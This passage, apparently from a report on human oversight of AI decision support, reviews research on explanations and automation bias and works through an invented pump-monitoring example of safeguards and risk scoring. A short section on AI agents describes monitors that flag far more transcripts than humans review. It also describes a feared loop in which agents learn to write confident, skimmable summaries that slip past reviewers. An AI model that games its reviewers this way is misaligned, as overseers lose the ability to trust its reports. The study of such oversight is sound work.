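The most favourable recent result comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists assessed 20 cases each, using a short description and at least one CT or MRI image per case. Of these radiologists, 24 worked without AI, and the rest saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

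| GPT-4's output | Radiologists | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Gain over the group without AI | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

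The last column covers cases in which both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2).

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their data support a weaker conclusion. Physicians did 12.2 points better with step-by-step reasons than without AI, but only 7.2 points better than with a bare diagnosis. Some of that 7.2-point advantage probably came from more accurate diagnoses, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it gave step-by-step reasons and in 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis.

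The radiologists also accepted wrong diagnoses about equally often in both formats. If the reasons had helped them spot errors, they should have accepted fewer. With step-by-step reasons, they accepted right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%). This gives no sign that they were checking the reasoning, but it does not prove that they ignored it, because the cases differed.

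Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasons had no significant effect when they compared only cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. Radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasons and 89.6% with only a diagnosis. The researchers argue that this comparison leaves out the cases in which AI support made the most difference. Radiologists did score higher with the step-by-step format when the researchers included all the cases and adjusted statistically for GPT-4's correctness. The explanations may therefore have helped, but there is little evidence about their effect when the advice is wrong, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases with step-by-step reasons, which 23 radiologists judged.

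The used-car experiment by Mishra, Spitzer and colleagues avoids the problem of unequal advice. They asked 240 people whether the prices in online listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had judged the prices beforehand, and the researchers chose the listings so that it was right about exactly 75% of them in every group. Half of the participants saw its reasons as well as its verdicts.

Explanations raised participants' acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The experiment had only a third as many judgements about wrong advice as about right advice, and the true rejection rate with explanations could plausibly be from about 31% to 44%. The results therefore do not rule out a moderate drop in the rejection of wrong advice.

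Explanations raised overall accuracy by about three percentage points, as the researchers had predicted, but they found no sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. Accuracy rose because people agreed with the AI more often, and it was usually right. Even the most accurate group, at 66.9%, would have scored higher by accepting all of the AI's advice.

Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. This raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and cut rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The effect came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. The researchers had designed the study so that agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right, but participants seem to have taken it as confirmation. The utility could cause the same mistake by showing operators separate verdicts based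 on vibration and temperature.

### The average effect of explanations

The used-car result is typical of a longer line of research. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) paired people with an AI about as accurate as they were, because earlier studies had found that explanations helped only when the AI alone outperformed the people. Working with the AI improved accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found much the same with explanations written by language models. People relied on the AI more, largely because they accepted more of its wrong predictions, and their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

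*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had an AI with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people without AI, but only 0.09 higher than people who had the AI without explanations. In the used-car experiment, where one standard deviation was 11.5 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations would be about one percentage point, or ten more correct decisions in 1,000.

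Even this may be an overestimate. The effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, such as those that assigned people to groups properly, compared with 0.28 in studies with a high risk. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, so an assessor cannot use the type of explanation to predict whether it will help.

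*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier analysis of 106 experiments, also found that explanations made no significant difference. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the combination beat both depended largely on whether the people or the AI were better at the task. In one set of experiments, an AI that was right 73% of the time raised people's accuracy at classifying birds from 81% to 90%. An AI with the same accuracy raised their accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews from 55% to 69%, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. People who know a task well may also be better at recognising when the AI is wrong, which is another reason to test real operators.

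Both analyses combine measures of overall performance, so neither can show whether people caught fewer of the AI's errors. Their results also depend on how researchers usually run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Where people had explanations but no such feedback, the person and the AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Where people had both, the pair performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although that estimate was uncertain.

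Feedback could plausibly have this effect, since people who never learn the outcome cannot find out which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. But no experiment in the analysis varied feedback directly, and the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. The utility could add a practice round in which operators learn the pump's true condition after each decision, then measure their decisions on new pumps. It should do this only if operators will also get feedback at work. Feedback would be hardest to arrange for wrong "continue" recommendations, which can go unnoticed for weeks.

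### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The leading account of the conflicting results is that explanations help when checking them takes less effort than redoing the task. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the costs and benefits of engaging with a task against those of accepting the AI's answer. In five studies, 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The difficulty of the maze and the explanation, as well as the payment for doing well, affected how often people accepted wrong answers, and some explanations reduced overreliance. In a maze, following a marked route is much quicker than finding one, and a route that runs through a wall is obviously wrong.

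In a similar case from Kim's experiment, the language model was asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and it wrongly answered yes. Its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, so a reader could see that the share was only about half. When explanations contradicted themselves like this, people accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanations were consistent.

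The account may also explain why heat maps work well in some tasks. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), experts in a manufacturing task had a median error rate five times lower with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. If a heat map marks a supposed defect, an inspector can look at that spot and judge it. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, heat maps in a personnel selection task increased people's reliance on correct advice but did not protect them from wrong advice. Highlighting part of an application does not show whether the applicant would do the job well, so the person still has to make the whole judgement. Similarly, a used-car buyer needs to know the market to tell whether the AI's reasons for a price are sound.

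Other results fit less well with the idea that explanations help when they make answers easy to check. Radiologists who could compare GPT-4's reasoning with the image accepted as many wrong diagnoses as they did without the reasoning. Johnson's participants deferred more when more money was at stake, even though they had more reason to check. In Kim's experiment, adding links to sources cut the acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% when there was no explanation, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Easy checking is a good reason to expect an explanation to help, but its effect on operators' decisions still needs to be tested.

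An assessor can choose which explanations to test by comparing how long an operator would need to check each one with how long the operator would need to judge the case without it. Judging a pump from its forty readings might take ten minutes. If an explanation points to a suspicious casing temperature, the operator might check it with a hand thermometer in two. A paragraph about how bearings typically wear takes only 20 seconds to read, but it is harder to check because the operator would have to go back through the readings to find out whether it applies to this pump.

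The check must also be able to reveal a mistake. An explanation for "shut down" identifies something abnormal that the operator can check for. An explanation for a wrong "continue" may correctly list vibration and temperature as normal, so checking them will only reassure the operator that a failing pump is sound. The utility may therefore find that explanations help operators cancel needless shutdowns but make them miss more failing pumps. If so, it could show explanations only for "shut down" recommendations, and test that version before introducing it.

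## Reducing and monitoring wrong reliance

Companies often have a person check automated recommendations for errors, but the CNIL (2024), France's data protection regulator, notes that human intervention sometimes worsens an automated system's results. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) presents research in which a human check increased the uptake of automated decisions but made them less accurate.

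The main safeguards, from strongest to weakest, are leaving the decision to people, limiting the system to cases it handles well, changing the workflow, changing the screen, and training the operator. The first two work even if the operator is tired or bored, while training depends on what the operator remembers to do. This ranking is based on how the safeguards work, because the experiments mostly test them one at a time.

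### Leaving the decision to people

Withholding an AI's advice prevents operators from relying on it when it is wrong, but can also make their decisions less accurate overall. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Some worked alone, and others had a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion with an explanation found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people without AI. Across all the meals, however, people with the AI did better, at 56% compared with 42%.

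The invented utility would face the same trade-off. Operators who see the recommendations make 885 right decisions a month, 30 on the pumps the system gets wrong and 855 on the rest. In the earlier example, operators working alone would get 50 and 750 right. Removing the recommendations would gain 20 right decisions and lose 105, which makes sense only if each decision gained matters over five times as much as each one lost. That could be true if most of the decisions gained involve failing pumps and most of those lost result in needless shutdowns.

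### Limiting the system to cases it handles well

The utility could let the system decide about ordinary pumps and give operators the rest without a recommendation. Somebody has to define which pumps count as ordinary, for instance by pump type or by the range of sensor readings in the test data. A 2025 report by the EU's data protection supervisor, also hosted by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD, 2025), describes it as wrong to assume that automated systems will hand atypical cases over to people.

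Whether this reduces errors depends on what operators do with the time it frees. In the earlier example, the system is wrong about 80 of the 200 hard pumps and 20 of the 800 easier ones, while operators working alone are wrong about 120 of the hard ones. If the system decided the easier pumps and operators judged the hard ones alone, as accurately as they do now, there would be 140 errors a month, up from 115 now.

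But operators would no longer spend most of their 40 hours on easy pumps. They could inspect 100 of the hard pumps on site, at 20 minutes each, and spend four minutes on each of the other 100. If the inspections are always right and operators still misjudge 60% of the rest, the total falls to 80 errors.

However, nobody then looks for the 20 errors among the easier pumps. The utility also has to recognise hard pumps in advance, and a model's estimate of its own uncertainty is least reliable for unusual pumps.

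### Making operators think first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person reason about the case. It comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca's experiment introduced it as a remedy for overreliance on AI, with three designs:

- People answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
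- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, while the screen told them that the AI was processing the image.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

When the AI was wrong, people using these designs found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. They chose the wrong ingredient the AI suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for the other group. The three designs did not differ significantly, and people did worse on these meals with any of them than with no AI.

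Overall accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Forcing improved decisions when the AI was wrong, but it seems to have also led people to reject some good advice. It therefore makes sense for a utility only if missing the AI's errors is a more serious problem than rejecting its correct advice.

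Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also rated these designs slightly lower on trust and preference, but those differences could be due to chance. The people who liked and trusted a system most tended to perform worst when it was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, that group's share of fully correct answers, including the best substitute, rose from 2% to 11%. Among other people it rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts on the simpler task of finding the ingredient.

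Newer tests are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written drafts along with the AI's plan for writing them. Three of the five drafts contained planted errors. Some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, others had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and others did both.

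According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. They reduced it more than the "what if" questions did, but no design produced a statistically significant reduction compared with the control group. People who answered the questions about assumptions gave the most accurate feedback in the raw figures but the least accurate after statistical adjustment. Participants found the two exercises combined the most helpful, although this combination did not significantly reduce overreliance either.

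Answering before consulting the AI has a more specific problem when the AI is a language model. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its answer first scored 85%, and those who answered before consulting it scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The model scored about 90% alone and its answers contained no planted errors, so following it was usually sensible. The trial is therefore better evidence of the risk of wasting good advice than of protection from bad advice.

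The physicians who answered before using the model then pasted their answers into it. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering these answers, but in 48% of a sample of these cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3% when it had not seen a physician's answer. An operator could mistake this repetition for a second opinion, which is another reason to keep the operator's answer from the model until it has finished its own analysis.

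*Who Does What?*, a study of the roles that language models play in human decisions, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

Even effective designs take up users' time. In Everett's trial, having physicians answer before the AI did added about a minute to a case that took ten or eleven minutes. The increase was a minute and a half after excluding physicians who had not followed the procedure. Making the utility's operators wait 30 seconds for each recommendation would take over eight hours a month, a fifth of their checking time. Having them judge every pump first, at ten minutes each, would take 167 hours a month, but they have only 40 hours for checking.

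The utility could instead require a first answer only for the 120 "continue" recommendations with the highest risk scores. This would take 20 hours and cover 12 of the 20 failing pumps in the earlier example.

### A traffic light on the screen

A change to the screen can direct the operator's attention without adding a compulsory step. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al., June 2026) tested such a change in a randomised trial. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors.

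The screen combined a notice giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests with a rating of each recommendation. The rating averaged the confidence of three models and was shown as a number and a traffic light. Under the trial's registered plan, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on those tests, green only at 100%, and orange in between.

Physicians who saw both features scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score averages all six cases, so if the gain came entirely from the three flawed ones, it was about 15 points on those.

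The trial did not test the two parts separately, so either could account for most of the gain. This matters to a buyer because the notice costs almost nothing, while the light needs three models to rate every recommendation.

The light also helps only when the rating models do not share the advising model's error. According to the registered plan, the three raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 had also given the advice. This may have done little harm in the trial, because the researchers had inserted the errors into the recommendations, and GPT-5.1 could detect an answer that it would not have given. It would probably flag fewer of its own mistakes, which are the ones physicians encounter at work.

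Suppose the utility's rating models mark 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 90 of the 900 right ones red. Then 40% of the red recommendations are wrong, compared with about 5% of the others, so it makes sense to check the red ones first. Checking all 150 takes 25 hours at ten minutes each. But the other 40 wrong recommendations now appear in a reassuring colour, and operators may examine them less carefully than they would without the ratings. The utility should therefore measure how often operators accept wrong recommendations of each colour.

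Explanations are a less reliable change to the screen, since they often increase agreement with right and wrong advice alike.

### Training

The evidence that training reduces wrong reliance is weak, though training is attractive because it requires no change to the system or workflow. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial had taken a 20-hour course, and planted errors still lowered their scores by about 14 points. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching people about their biases beforehand.

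In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend teaching operators which errors to expect, how to distinguish fluency from correctness, and how to notice when their attention is fading. Their position paper does not test these proposals. Training based on the system's actual mistakes seems most promising, because operators can look for a known error pattern more easily than they can act on general advice to be careful.

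Training also takes a lot of time. A 20-hour course for a dozen operators takes 240 operator-hours, as much time as they spend checking recommendations in six months.

### Time, authority and blame

None of these safeguards will help an operator who lacks the time or permission to disagree. According to the EU data protection supervisor's report on human oversight (EDPS, 2025), simply adding a person to the process guarantees nothing, and it is wrong to assume that operators have the authority to decide. At the utility, an operator on the night shift should be able to stop a pump without waking a manager. Requiring a manager's approval for every override, but not for agreement, encourages operators to agree with the system.

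Staffing plans should be based on how long a proper check takes. Judging a pump from its readings takes ten minutes, but the utility allows only 2.4, so it must either employ about four times as many people or have them check about a quarter as many pumps. Mitchell and colleagues also advise removing targets for output volume and choosing reviewers who gain nothing from approving the output.

Protection from blame matters because even well-founded overrides often turn out to be unnecessary. Of the 820 pumps marked "continue", 20 are failing and 800 are sound. Suppose an operator hears a noise that is ten times as likely from a failing pump as from a sound one. The odds that the pump is failing rise from 1 to 40 to 10 to 40, a probability of 20%. Sending someone to look is worthwhile, but four out of five such visits will find nothing wrong. If a manager criticises operators for those four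 visits, they will soon ignore noises. It is fairer to judge an override by what the operator knew at the time.

Operators also need regular practice without the system, since endoscopists may have lost some of their skill within months of getting AI help. Having a dozen operators each judge five pumps a month unaided would take ten hours, a quarter of their checking time. The utility could also use the results to see whether operators' skills are declining.

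Researchers have not settled which working conditions matter most. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) reviews studies of content moderation, the work of deciding which online posts to remove, and identifies 14 factors that influence whether human involvement is meaningful. Moderators handle enormous numbers of posts on a screen, so their work is more like that of a recruiter with 10,000 applications than that of an engineer who can walk over to a pump. The utility should therefore not assume that all 14 factors apply equally to its operators.

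### Agents that outpace their reviewers

The shortage of time is much worse with AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce plans, actions and reports faster than anyone can review them, and that people who face a stream of approval requests stop reading them closely. They describe experienced software developers who trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

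Companies that build the agents already review very little of their activity. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Even at the utility's 2.4 minutes each, reviewing every flagged transcript would take 100 full-time reviewers.

For such systems, requiring a person to approve every step mostly encourages them to click "yes" without checking. Mitchell and colleagues propose specifying which actions need approval, letting software check whatever requires no judgement, and grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. At the utility, an agent might order spare parts freely up to a set price but need an engineer's approval before changing a shutdown limit. This saves attention for serious decisions, but it fails if an action that seemed minor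 turns out to be dangerous.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train the next version on them, careless approvals could teach the agent to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is plausible, but they do not show that it has happened. There is little field evidence either way because, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, research is only beginning to examine how people oversee AI in real workplaces.

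### Why a low override rate proves little

Once the system is in use, the utility will probably look first at how often operators override it, because the software already records this. Suppose two utilities both have an override rate of 2%.

| | Good system, attentive operator | Poorer system, inattentive operator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations (of 1,000) | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 16 (80%) | 2 (2%) |
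| Right recommendations rejected | 4 of 980 | 18 of 900 |
| Total overrides | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| Wrong final decisions | 8 | 116 |

The second operator might as well be overriding at random. The two cases look identical because the override rate mixes three quantities:

override rate = (share of recommendations that are wrong × share of those rejected) + (share that are right × share of those rejected)

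A manager who knows only how often operators override the system cannot tell how many of those overrides correct mistakes. A manager who also knows the system's error rate can calculate the largest share of mistakes that operators could be catching. For example, if the system is wrong 10% of the time and operators override 2% of its recommendations, they catch at most a fifth of its mistakes.

A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that it could mean that users are becoming more acquiescent, but it could also mean that the system has improved.

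### What to monitor

To measure acceptance separately for right and wrong recommendations, the utility has to find out which ones were wrong. This is fairly easy for "shut down" recommendations, because an engineer examines the stopped pump, but it takes much more work for "continue" recommendations. Only one in 41 of those is wrong, so finding the 81 wrong ones needed for a reasonable estimate would take about 3,300 random inspections and 1,100 hours.

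Planting wrong cases takes far less work. The utility can take the readings of a pump that the system once wrongly marked "continue", show them under a current pump's number, and see whether the operator objects. Planting 27 cases a month would produce 81 in three months and take about an hour of operators' time each month. The utility would need more cases if the same operators judge many of them.

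The software must discard the operator's decision on a planted case so that it never affects a real pump. It should show the answer immediately, before anyone drives out to inspect the pump, which gives operators feedback they would otherwise rarely get. Planted cases test only what operators can notice on the screen, because the sound of the real pump would reveal that the case was planted. Operators should know that the utility plants cases, but not which ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed cases with a break, a change of task or retraining.

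Time per decision can give an earlier warning. Mitchell and colleagues recommend looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the case is more complicated. An operator who confirms the system's assessment of a borderline pump in eight seconds has probably not opened the vibration chart. However, experts recognise familiar cases quickly, so a short time does not prove carelessness, and a long time may only mean that the operator was interrupted.

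Recording how long people take is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people may adapt to whatever their manager measures. If the utility rewards long reviews, operators can leave the case open. It is better to use timing data to decide where to plant cases or observe a shift, and to keep it out of performance reviews.

Complaints and reversals can reveal mistakes that everyone inside the organisation missed. In lending or recruitment, the organisation should record how many people challenge a decision, how many challenges succeed, and whether the operator had followed the system. At the utility, the equivalents are pumps that engineers restart soon after a shutdown and pumps that fail within weeks of a "continue".

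A low number of complaints is weak evidence that a system's decisions are right, because people may not know that an automated system was involved, as EDPS notes. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 20 complain and 10 win. Half of the challenged refusals were wrong, but the lender can't infer from this the error rate among the other 980 applicants, who may have had weaker cases or not known that they could object. The lender should also have someone review a random sample of those refusals without seeing the system's recommendation.

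## Scoring the risks

Once the utility has tested its operators and chosen its safeguards, someone has to decide how serious the remaining risks are and which to tackle first. Safety engineers usually define risk by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and Steimers and Schneider adopt this definition in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*.

Likelihood is harder to score than severity. A pump manufacturer can count failures in years of repair records, but AI systems rarely have such a history. Public databases collect news reports of AI incidents, but they don't record how many decisions each system got right, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI in US critical infrastructure (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), warns that operators are taking on risks that are not yet well understood. It contrasts a bank, where a failed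 model might trigger an unneeded fraud alert, with a water utility, where the pipes might run dry. This understates what can go wrong at a bank, as OQ's refused loan shows, but the same error rate can do far more harm in one system than in another.

### Expert scores in place of incident data

Sikorski considers three ways to assess these risks. A quantitative assessment needs probabilities from past incidents, and he found no systematic collection of them for AI. A qualitative assessment can use the Delphi method, in which experts answer rounds of anonymous questionnaires to move towards a consensus, and it produces scenarios and rough likelihoods. He prefers a semi-quantitative approach because experts can draw on experience from related fields even when they have no data on AI. They rate each risk on a numerical scale, and a formula combines the ratings.

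His process has five steps:

1. The team identifies possible damages, their triggers and policies that could prevent them, using catalogues such as his own.
2. It estimates the likelihood and consequences of each risk.
3. It presents the results in a form that the customer can interpret.
4. The team and the customer turn the results into policies and actions.
5. The organisation carries these out and monitors what happens.

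The team then repeats the process, because the system and its surroundings change. Sikorski wants the system's developers and experts from outside AI and IT to take part, and everyone to agree on the scoring method beforehand. At the utility, those experts might include a pump engineer, an operator and somebody who handles household complaints. The developers know facts that nobody else does, but a supplier benefits from low risk scores, so it would be sensible to let the developers answer questions but not vote.

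Sikorski has tried only part of this process, in a pilot study. Steimers and Schneider's version begins one step earlier, when the team decides how much risk it will accept. This order is better, because a team that sees the score first can set the limit just above it.

The lack of incident data only partly justifies expert scoring. The utility cannot look up how often operators elsewhere miss a failing pump, but it can measure how often its own operators accept wrong recommendations. It needs expert opinion mainly for what it cannot test, such as the harm from a rare accident.

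### What the standards add

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 23894, describes how organisations that develop or use AI can make risk management part of their ordinary activities. The European standards bodies adopted it unchanged in February 2024 as CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024). Each organisation can adapt the guidance, so two utilities could both follow it and give the same pump different risk scores.

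ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, covers the management system around the assessment, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI. Organisations of any size that provide or use AI can be certified against it. A certificate shows that the utility has a process for assessing risks, but does not guarantee that it scored this one correctly. The European adoption is still a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, which went out for comment in November 2025 and has a publication date of January 2028 in its catalogue entry.

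NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Assessors who cite the framework should therefore note which version they used. Under an executive order of September 2026, NIST is also introducing the term "super intelligence" into its communications, so anyone searching for the framework may come across that term.

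NIST plans a supplement for critical infrastructure, and ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists water among the sectors it will cover. Sheh and Stanley (2026) outline the plan in *Concept Note*. Their examples include plant monitoring systems that raise the same problem as the utility's, since somebody has to notice when conditions move outside the range in which the system was verified. They also list explainability and fail-safe operation among the sector's strict requirements. The supplement could eventually help the utility decide what to demand from a supplier.

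For now, a team that follows all three documents has to decide for itself whether to score a failing pump left running as a 6 or an 8.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways something can go wrong and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. A high detection rating means people are unlikely to catch the fault before it does harm. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and usually works on the faults with the highest numbers first.

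Suppose the utility's team scores the case in which the system tells operators to keep a failing pump running. It rates severity at 8, because the pump may be ruined and households may lose their water. It rates occurrence at 4, because this happens 20 times a month among 1,000 pumps. An operator reviews every recommendation, so the team assumes that most of these mistakes come to light and rates detection at 3:

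8 × 4 × 3 = 96

Then the tests show that operators accept 70% of the system's errors. The team raises the detection rating to 8:

8 × 4 × 8 = 256

The pump and the model have not changed. The first score was too low because the team counted the human check as a safeguard without testing it.

To prevent this, the utility can tie the detection rating to the test result. The rating could be 1 if operators accept less than 10% of wrong recommendations, 2 if they accept 10% to 19%, and so on up to 10 for 90% or more. On this scale, the original rating of 3 would mean that operators accept only 20% to 29% of wrong recommendations, a claim that needed justification.

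Poor explainability and automation bias both affect the score mainly through detection. Giving "lack of explainability" its own row would count the same harm twice, and a team could not rate its severity without knowing which mistakes the missing explanation would hide. Decisions about people are the exception. A loan applicant who never learns why a lender refused her is worse off even if the refusal was right, so the missing explanation deserves a separate row. Biases that entered through the training data, such as the inspectors' preference for the harbour, belong under occurrence, because they make the system wrong more often.

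The team also needs a row for mistakes that the operator introduces by cancelling correct shutdowns. Without explanations, operators accept 14 of the 20 wrong "continue" recommendations and cancel 5 of the 100 correct shutdowns, which leaves 19 failing pumps running. With explanations, they accept 16 and cancel 2, which leaves 18. A team that scored only the first row would raise its detection rating from 8 to 9 and the risk priority number from 256 to 288, and would conclude that explanations had increased the risk from failing pumps.

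### The objection to multiplying ranks

FMEA ratings are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, although multiplying the ratings treats it that way.

The distortion can be large. Suppose the team also scores needless shutdowns, giving them 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection. The product is 192, so a failing pump left running, at 256, scores only a third higher. Suppose also that a missed failure costs the utility €5,000 and a needless stop €200. Before any human check, the system's 20 missed failures would cost €100,000 a month and its 80 needless stops €16,000, a more than sixfold difference. The scores understate this gap because the severity ratings of 8 and 3 represent a 25-fold difference in cost per error.

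The order of the risks can change too. If the team had rated the missed failure 5 for severity, it would still have correctly ranked that failure as worse than a needless stop, rated 3. But the product would have been 160, and the team would have worked on needless stops first.

Multiplying the scores can also rank a catastrophic fault below a less serious one. A fault that could kill someone but happens very rarely and is very hard to notice might score 10 × 1 × 9 = 90, below a moderate nuisance at 5 × 5 × 4 = 100. A common precaution is to review every fault with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its overall score.

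FMEA is still useful because it requires the team to ask of every failure who would notice it and how. Steimers and Schneider seem right to list it among the methods for identifying hazards and to put the analysis of damage and probability in a separate step. The team should read the three ratings side by side and treat their product as a rough guide at most.

### Weighing risks in pairs

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), experts compare two risks at a time instead of rating each out of ten. They state how many times as important one is as the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. Sikorski used it with an expert panel in his pilot study, and *A Novel AHP-PRISM Risk Assessment Method* applied a version of it in a nuclear power plant.

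Suppose the utility's panel compares three sources of risk by how much each contributes to keeping failing pumps in service. It judges operators' wrong reliance to be three times as important as unfaithful explanations and six times as important as biased inspection records, and unfaithful explanations to be twice as important as biased records. The ratio is therefore 6:2:1.

| | Wrong reliance | Unfaithful explanations | Biased records | Weight |
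|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reliance | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Unfaithful explanations | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Biased records | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.11 |

To get the weights, the assessor divides each entry in a column by the column's total. The first column adds up to 1.5, and 1 divided by 1.5 is 0.67. Every column gives the same result here because the answers are perfectly consistent (three times two is six). Real answers rarely are, so the assessor averages across the columns or uses software.

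The method also includes a check for contradictions. If the panel had called wrong reliance only twice as important as biased records, that answer would have conflicted with its other two comparisons, which imply a ratio of six. The usual measure of inconsistency would have been about 0.12, above the customary limit of 0.10, and the assessor would have asked the panel to reconsider.

The utility can use the weights to divide its effort. With 90 hours for further investigation, it might spend 60 on reliance, 20 on explanations and 10 on the records. But the weights are relative and would stay at 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11 if all three risks doubled, so AHP cannot show whether the system is safe enough. A panel's answers can also be consistent but wrong. A panel that had never seen the operator tests might have given wrong reliance the lowest weight without contradicting itself.

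### What each arrangement costs

If the utility has measured rates and can put a price on each kind of mistake, it can calculate the expected loss directly. *Assessing the Expected Losses from Threats to Banking Information Systems* (2023) uses a formula that multiplies two probabilities by the damage. For a pump, these could be the chance that the system wrongly outputs "continue" (2%) and the chance that the operator accepts this (70%). At €5,000 per missed failure, the expected loss is €70 a month per pump, or €70,000 a month for 1,000 pumps.

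A full comparison also includes needless stops and the failing pumps that operators leave running when they override correct warnings. In the table, operators are assumed to accept "shut down" and "continue" recommendations at the same rates. The rates for operators with and without explanations are the earlier figures. Operators who have to answer before they see the recommendation are assumed to accept 93% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones. All the figures are invented.

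| Arrangement | Failing pumps left running | Needless stops | Right decisions | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System decides alone | 20 | 80 | 900 | €116,000 |
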